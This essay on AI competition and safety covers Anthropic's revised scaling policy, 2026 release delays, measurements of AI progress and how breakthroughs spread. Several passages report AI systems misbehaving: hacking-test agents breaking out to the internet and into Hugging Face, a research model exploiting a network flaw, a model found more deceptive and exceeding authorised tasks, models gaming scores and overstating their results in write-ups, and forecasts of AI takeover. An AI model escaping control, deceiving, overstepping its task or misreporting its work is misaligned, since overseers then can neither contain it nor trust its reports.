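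The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* simplified the new rule by summarising it as a decision not to stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains two commitments to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

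The first commitment applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves similarly when capabilities are public, taking more care the larger its lead. The commitment has the same weakness, because Anthropic no longer has to delay when the race is close, which is when danger is greatest in that model.

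The second commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it can. A player in a stag hunt behaves the same way, holding back as long as the others do. But the commitment does not apply if even one of these competitors is careless, or too secretive to provide the evidence.

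The policy also covers decisions to go ahead on the grounds that rivals' systems make the danger unavoidable. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards, apart from anything it redacts. A revision in April 2026 made clear that Anthropic may pause even when none of its commitments requires it to.

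Anthropic gives competition as a reason for the rewrite. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". It weakened its promise because of what it expected its rivals to do, and such expectations can drive a race even when they are wrong.

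The company had other reasons too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the old thresholds had proved much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had been slow to act, and some safeguards planned for later models may be impossible for any company to achieve alone. RAND, a research institute, judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies, a problem that a company with no rivals would also have faced.

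Pressure from the Pentagon is a less likely explanation. On the day Anthropic published the rewrite, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. But those limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, are a separate matter, and the main advocate of the new policy had been pushing for it for about a year.

Critics have focused on trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, examines how far the company broke promises that others had relied on. That objection applies even if the new policy is more realistic, because a promise that a company drops when competition makes it a disadvantage can't reassure rivals in a stag hunt. There is less evidence that the rewrite made Anthropic less careful in practice. The company said it would maintain or improve the protections against chemical and biological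 weapons that it introduced in May 2025.

### Researchers who resigned

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a scientist at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". He also warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then echoed that warning. Jon Benton, who had left Anthropic shortly before Coxon, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard.

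Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since agreed with much of this argument about the danger, but he disagrees about his company's record. Days after Coxon's resignation, he called for the industry to slow down when safeguards can't keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

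David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

These people knew how their companies worked, and Coxon explicitly blamed a race. But the most worried employees are also the most likely to resign, so their views may not be typical. More than 1,100 AI company employees signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, so worry is not confined to those who leave. A harder problem is telling why a company is "underinvesting", or spending less than it should. It might do so because of its rivals or because its managers think the danger is small, and someone who resigns over the shortfall may not know which.

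### The delays of 2026

OpenAI unilaterally slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026, which no company would do if competitive pressure were overwhelming. The month before, it had disclosed that AI agents in a test of hacking ability had got onto the internet and broken into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

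OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and kept many other projects involving Astra paused until they met stricter security rules. It also expanded its automatic monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, a substantial amount in an industry short of computing power.

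The slowdown counts against the strongest version of the premise, in which rivals' speed leaves a company no choice. But more than a general commitment to safety helps explain it. The company's framework required it to slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place, and it followed that written rule despite intense competition. The break-in had also made the danger much harder to dismiss. In the earlier game tables, making an accident worse for both players was enough to make patience worthwhile, provided the rival was patient too.

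The same episode also gives the premise some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* points out that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI said it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run that used tools. Haste could have caused that gap, but so could an honest mistake about where the risk lay.

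In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites the decision as an example of holding back a model until it meets the company's standards, and acknowledges that stricter requirements slow its releases. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably delayed the company by weeks rather than years. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because few businesses want to give their files and passwords to a system that deceives them and exceeds its instructions.

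OpenAI stopped work again that same month. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September to get limited access to the internet, and the company halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. The halt is better evidence of care than a delayed product, because it interrupted the research that OpenAI's future position depends on.

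On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next big training run from November to January. It had already restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the six-week delay and called such delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems that make its models harder to steal. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that the company has kept smaller-scale research going, which will make up some of the lost time.

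Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance about the others. The record fits this description for long slowdowns, but not for short ones. Both companies accepted delays of weeks without a promise from anyone, but neither has accepted a delay of a year, and the disadvantage of waiting grows with every month that a rival keeps working.

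### Commercial and legal reasons for care

Competition can also reward safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", and his main example is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this account, but there is some outside support for it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one. The effect is weaker for precautions outsiders never see, such as a long internal test.

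AI shares fell in September after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, but Anthropic's shares jumped in November on the news that it was delaying its next model (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors may dislike an industry-wide slowdown more than a short delay at one company, or they may have been reacting to something else. Anthropic had been listed for only 11 days, too short a time to learn much from its share price.

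Companies also have a legal reason to be careful. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union, which make developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Publication makes it harder for companies to weaken their safety commitments unnoticed, but they still have a good deal of freedom to decide how demanding their frameworks should be.

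Lawsuits threaten companies more directly. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and sometimes assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims, but the threat of damages gives every AI company a reason to prevent harm to identifiable customers. It gives less reason to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

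### The Boeing 737 Max

The Boeing 737 Max shows what strong evidence for the premise would look like. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering a new design, but within weeks it committed to fitting new engines to the 737, whose basic design dated from the 1960s.

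The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing didn't mention the software in the pilots' manual. The company also wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed it. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

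A committee of the US House of Representatives investigated Boeing for 18 months and listed pressure to compete with Airbus as the first of its themes. It also blamed mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, a culture of concealment at Boeing, and a regulator that had delegated much of its checking to Boeing's own employees. Rivalry therefore explains Boeing's hurry and its reluctance to require pilot training better than it explains the engineering mistakes.

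Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent for self-regulation failing under competitive pressure, and expects the pressure to be greater in AI. The case shows how competition can make a company less careful, because Boeing set its timetable in response to a rival's product and cut precautions that its customers could not easily see. It is less useful for judging how large the effect will be in AI. Regulators grounded the 737 Max for 20 months, which cost Boeing many billions of dollars and left Airbus better off, whereas the kind of AI disaster that theorists of racing fear would also hurt the careful competitor. Flying also became much safer over the decades in which Boeing and Airbus competed, partly because of strict certification and independent crash investigations. AI developers face far weaker versions of both.

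Even the committee could not observe how Boeing would have acted without competition from Airbus, but it could read the company's emails and contracts and compare its plans before and after Airbus acted. The public evidence about AI companies is mostly their own statements, leaks to newspapers and accounts from people who left. If the state lawsuits against OpenAI go to trial, they may reveal internal documents that could show why the company shortened a test or chose a launch date.

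## What counts as a sudden breakthrough and where one could come from

In the race models, a breakthrough would be a sudden rise in one team's capability. Real AI companies have no single capability number, so a practical definition has to be based on the trend: a breakthrough is an advance that puts one group clearly ahead of where past progress was heading. Its size is the number of months that normal progress would have needed to reach the same point.

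### Measuring a jump in months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch had calculated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a 5-point gain is just over four months of normal progress.

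The four months measure Fable 5.2's full gain over the earlier record, which overstates the departure from the trend because some progress was due between the two releases anyway. If GPT-6 Astra had held the record for two months, for example, the trend alone would have added 2.3 points. Only the other 2.7 points, worth a little over two months, would have been unexpected. The estimate also depends on the choice of trend. If the best score is now rising by 28 points a year, a gain of 5 points is worth only about two months, even before subtracting any expected progress.

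*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but may not show how much better one is than another. Measuring progress in months avoids part of this problem, because anyone can look up when the best model first reached a given score, whatever the score means. But a new record is beyond all earlier scores, so converting it to months requires assuming that the trend would have continued in a straight line.

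Small jumps may also be noise. Claude Opus 4.6 came out slightly above the trend for the length of task a model can complete half the time, but Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this was well within the margin of error. At an 80% success rate, the same model was on the trend or just below it.

### Scores, practical effects and surprises

A record score can make little difference to most users. Fable 5.2 got 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, more than double GPT-6 Astra's 29.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Its lead was much smaller on a coding test (69.9% to 65.5%), and it came second to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* found it no better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5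 for most everyday purposes, and recommended it for long or difficult tasks.

A small improvement in a model's success rate can also be important. A model that makes a scientific discovery once in a hundred attempts has a success rate barely higher than one that never does, but it may be far more valuable. In a race, a new ability matters if it helps its owner win, and an average over many tests can hide that.

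Other jumps look sudden only to outsiders, because a company worked in secret and then released the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent researchers to study Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that they learned of three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have argued that progress was steady apart from one jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April. With the unreleased models included, progress looks more like a continuing acceleration.

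Rivals react to what they can see, so a surprise of this sort might change their behaviour as much as a real jump would. But they could mistake months of hidden, steady work for a single lucky discovery, and wrongly expect the leader to slow down again.

### How often technology has jumped

The most thorough search for jumps in the history of technology comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Its staff collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt technological change, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019), and investigated those that looked most promising. For each trend, they calculated how many years an advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. They called a jump substantial if it equaled at least ten years of progress, and large if it equaled at least a hundred.

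AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends from 21 case studies. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and 15 had a large one. Together they had 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. But many of these jumps depended on patchy historical data, and only ten events produced a large jump that clearly broke with the past trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes these ten events. One is the first nuclear weapon, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. Another is the discovery in 1987 of a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier superconductors. Both came from a new physical principle or a new class of material. Others came from building something familiar on a far larger scale. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858,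 was so long that no ship surpassed its length for four decades. The George Washington Bridge opened in 1931 with a main span nearly twice as long as the previous record.

A technology can make a large jump on one measure without making one on another. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that the first nuclear weapons delivered more explosive power per dollar than ordinary bombs. The *Great Eastern* failed commercially as a passenger ship, but in 1866 it laid a telegraph cable across the Atlantic, another of the ten events.

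AI Impacts (2015) describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. The count is therefore not the chance that a typical technology will jump. The study's threshold for a jump was also far larger than what could matter in a race. At the recent rate, a ten-year jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 140 points. When the leading companies are only months apart, a six-month jump could change who leads, but it would be too small for a study like this one to count.

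### A new algorithm

An algorithm here means any part of the method for building a model, such as the structure of its network or the way it learns. Researchers measure improvements in algorithms by how much less computing power is needed to reach the same result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that algorithms improved about 20,000-fold over nine years by this measure.

The best-known single idea from that period is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models now use. It contributed a factor of about 7 to the 20,000-fold gain over nine years. Because improvements multiply, its share of the gain is log 7 divided by log 20,000, or about 20%, which is equivalent to nearly two years of normal algorithmic progress. It would have been an enormous breakthrough if one company had obtained it all at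 once and kept it to itself.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes even more of the progress to a few ideas. Most of the many individual improvements it tested were small. Together, the improvements that work equally well at any scale raised models' efficiency less than tenfold, about a tenth of the total gain. Two changes account for 88% of the gain at the levels of computing power developers used in 2023. One is the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, to the transformer. The other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, which DeepMind published in 2022 and named after its model Chinchilla.

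Both of these changes bring larger gains when a developer has more computing power, which helps to explain why the two studies differ so much on how important the transformer was. Small-scale tests can easily underestimate such a change. If its benefit doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power, a team that sees a twofold gain at a thousandth of full scale would see a sixteenfold gain at full scale.

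So a small group could have the decisive idea without being able to benefit from it, while a rival with more chips gains much more from the same idea. For the same reason, a great idea may not cause a sudden jump. The benefits of the transformer arrived over several years, as developers trained larger models, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* found no clear change in the pace of algorithmic progress after 2017. An idea is most likely to cause a jump if it works immediately on the computers a company already has.

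### A large increase in computing power

A developer can also get ahead of the trend by training a much larger model than anyone expected. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. That was more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, a model of much the same design released the year before.

Such leaps are harder now that the trend is steep. If the computing power used for the largest training runs normally grows fourfold a year, a company that wants to get one year ahead in a single step needs a run 16 times as large as last year's best. New data centres take a long time to build and are difficult to hide, and the makers of AI chips sell to several competitors. A company could move faster by shifting chips from its customers and smaller experiments to one large run. Rivals would find this much harder to notice, but the company could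 do it only once and would lose sales and research.

The Indian Express reported that METR was confident Anthropic's faster progress in 2026 did not come from faster growth in the computing power the company used for training.

### AI that improves AI

The third possible source is automated AI research, which could cause a breakthrough without a single great idea or a larger data centre. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, which then improve the software further, and the cycle repeats.

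Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether the loop would outpace diminishing returns. The answer depends on r, the number of times the software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research ever done on it. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, but if r is below 1 it slows down even with AI doing all the work.

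The reason is easiest to see in a simplified version of their argument, in which the stock of chips is fixed and the pace of research is proportional to the quality of the software. Each doubling of the software needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. But that research now happens twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take this long:

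| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

With r at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in 41 months, which is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the process first. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, added such limits, along with a speed-up when automated researchers first start work. Their central guess for r was 1.2, but they thought it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

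The main objection is that research needs more than thinking. Researchers also have to run experiments, which need chips, and training a new model takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so these could keep getting faster as well. Their reply is reasonable, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* weakens it. If most past gains came from ideas that help only as computing power grows, then r may be much lower for a loop limited to the chips it already has.

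The loop in which AI improves AI could eventually include chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes between AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips, and AI that helps manufacture more of them. A sudden breakthrough would most likely start with software, because a company can update the software on its computers in a day, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

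### How far automation has got

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

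Individual employees report much larger gains than the company as a whole. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were writing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If individuals really work several times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast, something else must be slowing the rest of the work.

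An acceleration like this can create a lead without any single breakthrough. If Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before while its rivals kept to the old pace, it would gain almost a month of normal progress on them every month. But its rivals also use AI in their research, so the real gain is probably much smaller.

The evidence on what AI can do without human help is more certain about the rate of improvement than about the current level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best public models have now reached 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's method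 and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A test of whether AI can come up with a new idea points the other way. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on graphics chips and asked them to invent a better training method. They compared the results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original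 than they were. Two newer models that already knew about the human method still failed to match it.

These findings are compatible. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and AI companies train their models heavily on such tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. Owen and Bye's test required a good idea and an honest judgement of whether it worked. Similarly, in a study described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI agents did all the engineering needed to study two research questions, but the people who had originally worked on those questions rejected both papers. Owen and Bye tested only one innovation, though, and used models that their makers have since replaced.

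OpenAI's internal data suggests how large the difference between tests and real work might be. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a time horizon of roughly three hours, against 27 hours on METR's tasks. At METR's doubling rate, the time horizon grows ninefold in about 11 months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind its performance on benchmarks. If Naam is right, forecasts based on benchmarks would predict fully automated research too early. But the success rate on OpenAI's tasks still doubled in seven months, which is fast.

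### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Researchers disagreed about whether AI would advance smoothly or abruptly long before there was much data. The best-known version of the dispute is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They debated it at length in 2021.

Christiano expects mostly continuous progress. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, somebody will build one that is fairly good at it, which will already be valuable enough to attract money and competitors. He therefore expects the stronger system to be a modest improvement on systems already in wide use. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he made this precise by predicting that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At its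 recent growth rate, the economy takes more than twenty years to double, so even his "slow" takeoff would mean faster economic growth than at any time in history.

Yudkowsky expects a threshold in AI progress. He notes that human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and built in much the same way, yet only humans developed science and went to the Moon. He also cites the reactor that Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942, which they built by adding uranium and graphite a layer at a time. Below a certain point the chain reaction died out, and just above it the reaction grew by itself. The value r = 1 in Eth and Davidson's argument is a threshold of the same kind.

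Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select for the ability to build technology, whereas AI companies are trying hard to build useful systems at every stage. His view fits the reactor example better than it might seem, because growth accelerates gradually if r is only slightly above 1. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes only 11% less time than the last, which gives competitors time to notice and respond.

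Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find predictions on which they disagreed. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but this is weak evidence for abrupt progress, because a smooth trend can also be steeper than people expect.

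Christiano now expects very fast change. In November 2026 he said there was "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or of the government being overthrown, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. These forecasts don't mean he has adopted Yudkowsky's view of how progress happens, since continuous progress can still be too fast for anyone to react to.

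Christiano's view would gain support if AI kept speeding up research by gradually larger amounts before it could do the research alone, if several companies reached each new level within months of one another, and if unreleased models followed the same trend as released ones. METR's findings at Anthropic fit the first prediction fairly well. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if one change to a model's design delivered years of progress, or if AI went quickly from being unable to invent useful training methods to being better at it than people, with little sign of improvement in between. The poor results in Owen and Bye's test do not rule that out. Smooth progress so far is only weak evidence against his view, because he expects the break at a threshold that AI may not have reached.

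AI companies hold the most useful evidence and have a reason to keep it private. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most informative findings from the published report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that revealing what was driving the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

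## How long a breakthrough stays with the group that made it

Anthropic's reluctance to publish what was driving its acceleration makes sense only if rivals could use the information, and they usually can. Diffusion, the spread of an advance to other groups, happens when rivals discover the same thing themselves, read about it, hire people who understand it, train on the finished model's answers, or steal it. Several of these tend to happen at once, so it is often impossible to tell how much each contributed.

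### How rivals catch up

Independent discovery is common because the leading companies hire people with similar training, buy similar chips and work on many of the same problems. Smaller companies can make discoveries too. DeepSeek, which had fewer chips than its American rivals, invented both a way to reduce the memory a model needs for long texts and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less computing power. But testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that AI companies use most of their computing power on experiments, and that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies with few chips are therefore unlikely to consistently invent new methods faster than companies with many.

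A breakthrough spreads fastest when the company that made it publishes it. Google published the transformer, and its competitors built their businesses on it. Companies now reveal much less about their best models, but rivals can do a lot with a partial description. DeepMind released few details about AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, yet within seven months of its release a small academic team had come close to reproducing it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, gives away much more, because anyone can then run and modify the model.

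A follower that understands a new method still has to train a model. If it understood the leader's new system completely on the day it came out but needed three months to train its own, the leader would have three more months to make progress.

Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that rarely appears in papers, such as which promising ideas failed. California, where most of the leading companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, though taking confidential files is still illegal. Higher pay tends to draw researchers to the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore probably spread ideas faster among the American companies than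 from the United States to China.

A follower can also learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. In a technique called distillation, the follower asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges, which it attributed to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to its design.

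Epoch AI guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation could make a follower's computing power go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. How well distillation works depends heavily on the size of the model being trained. After training on answers from DeepSeek's R1, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 73% of the problems on a difficult mathematics test, against 80% for R1 itself, but one with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 29%. Distillation also helps a company catch up more than it helps it get ahead. Leaders can slow it by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding their models' intermediate reasoning, or keeping their best models off the market. One person familiar with Zhipu's plans told Reuters that such safeguards had helped delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5.

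Theft is the hardest channel to measure, because successful thieves have good reason to hide it. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Stealing a finished model would save a rival the whole cost of training it. RAND judges that no company can yet keep out the most capable state hackers, which suggests that such a theft is a real possibility.

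The atomic bomb shows both the value of theft and its limits. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The programme still took four years after Hiroshima, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole an AI model would need chips to make much use of it, and the model would be out of date within months unless they could also improve it.

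Followers benefit from a rival's breakthrough even if the rival reveals no methods, because they learn that the breakthrough is possible. Suppose a research project costs $50 million and would be worth $200 million if it succeeded. A company that gives it a one-in-ten chance can expect only $20 million back, so it doesn't start. If a rival's success raises that estimate to one in two, the expected return becomes $100 million, so the project is worth trying. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. In 1954 Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes, and John Landy beat his time 46 days later, although Landy had been getting close to four minutes for more than a year. A company could keep a breakthrough to itself for longer by not announcing it, but then it would have trouble using it to win customers or investors.

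### Export controls

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Some Chinese companies got around this by renting chips in other countries' data centres. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of such computing. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company's usual six months between major releases could become a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not arrive until the middle of 2027. Moonshot may keep some of that computing, because the department will consider licence requests case by case.

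Blocking distillation and restricting chips slow different kinds of work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that developers use other models' answers mainly in the later stages of training, so losing them delays smaller updates first. Losing rented chips hurts the long initial training runs behind flagship models. Chinese chips may eventually replace them, but so far they have been unreliable substitutes. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

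### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem at length before answering, and hid most of that working from users. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, along with the model's weights and a paper describing its training. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched the 17 December 2024 version of o1 on several mathematics and programming benchmarks, according to Mynavi News' *中国AIは本当にOpenAIに追いついたのか？* (2026).

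R1 came four months after the first preview of o1, but only about five weeks after the version it matched. Both figures understate DeepSeek's lag, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December. OpenAI didn't release o3 until April 2025. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, o3 scores 147, while an improved R1 from May 2025 scores 142.

The reported cost of catching up was even more confusing, because people used at least three different figures:

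| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
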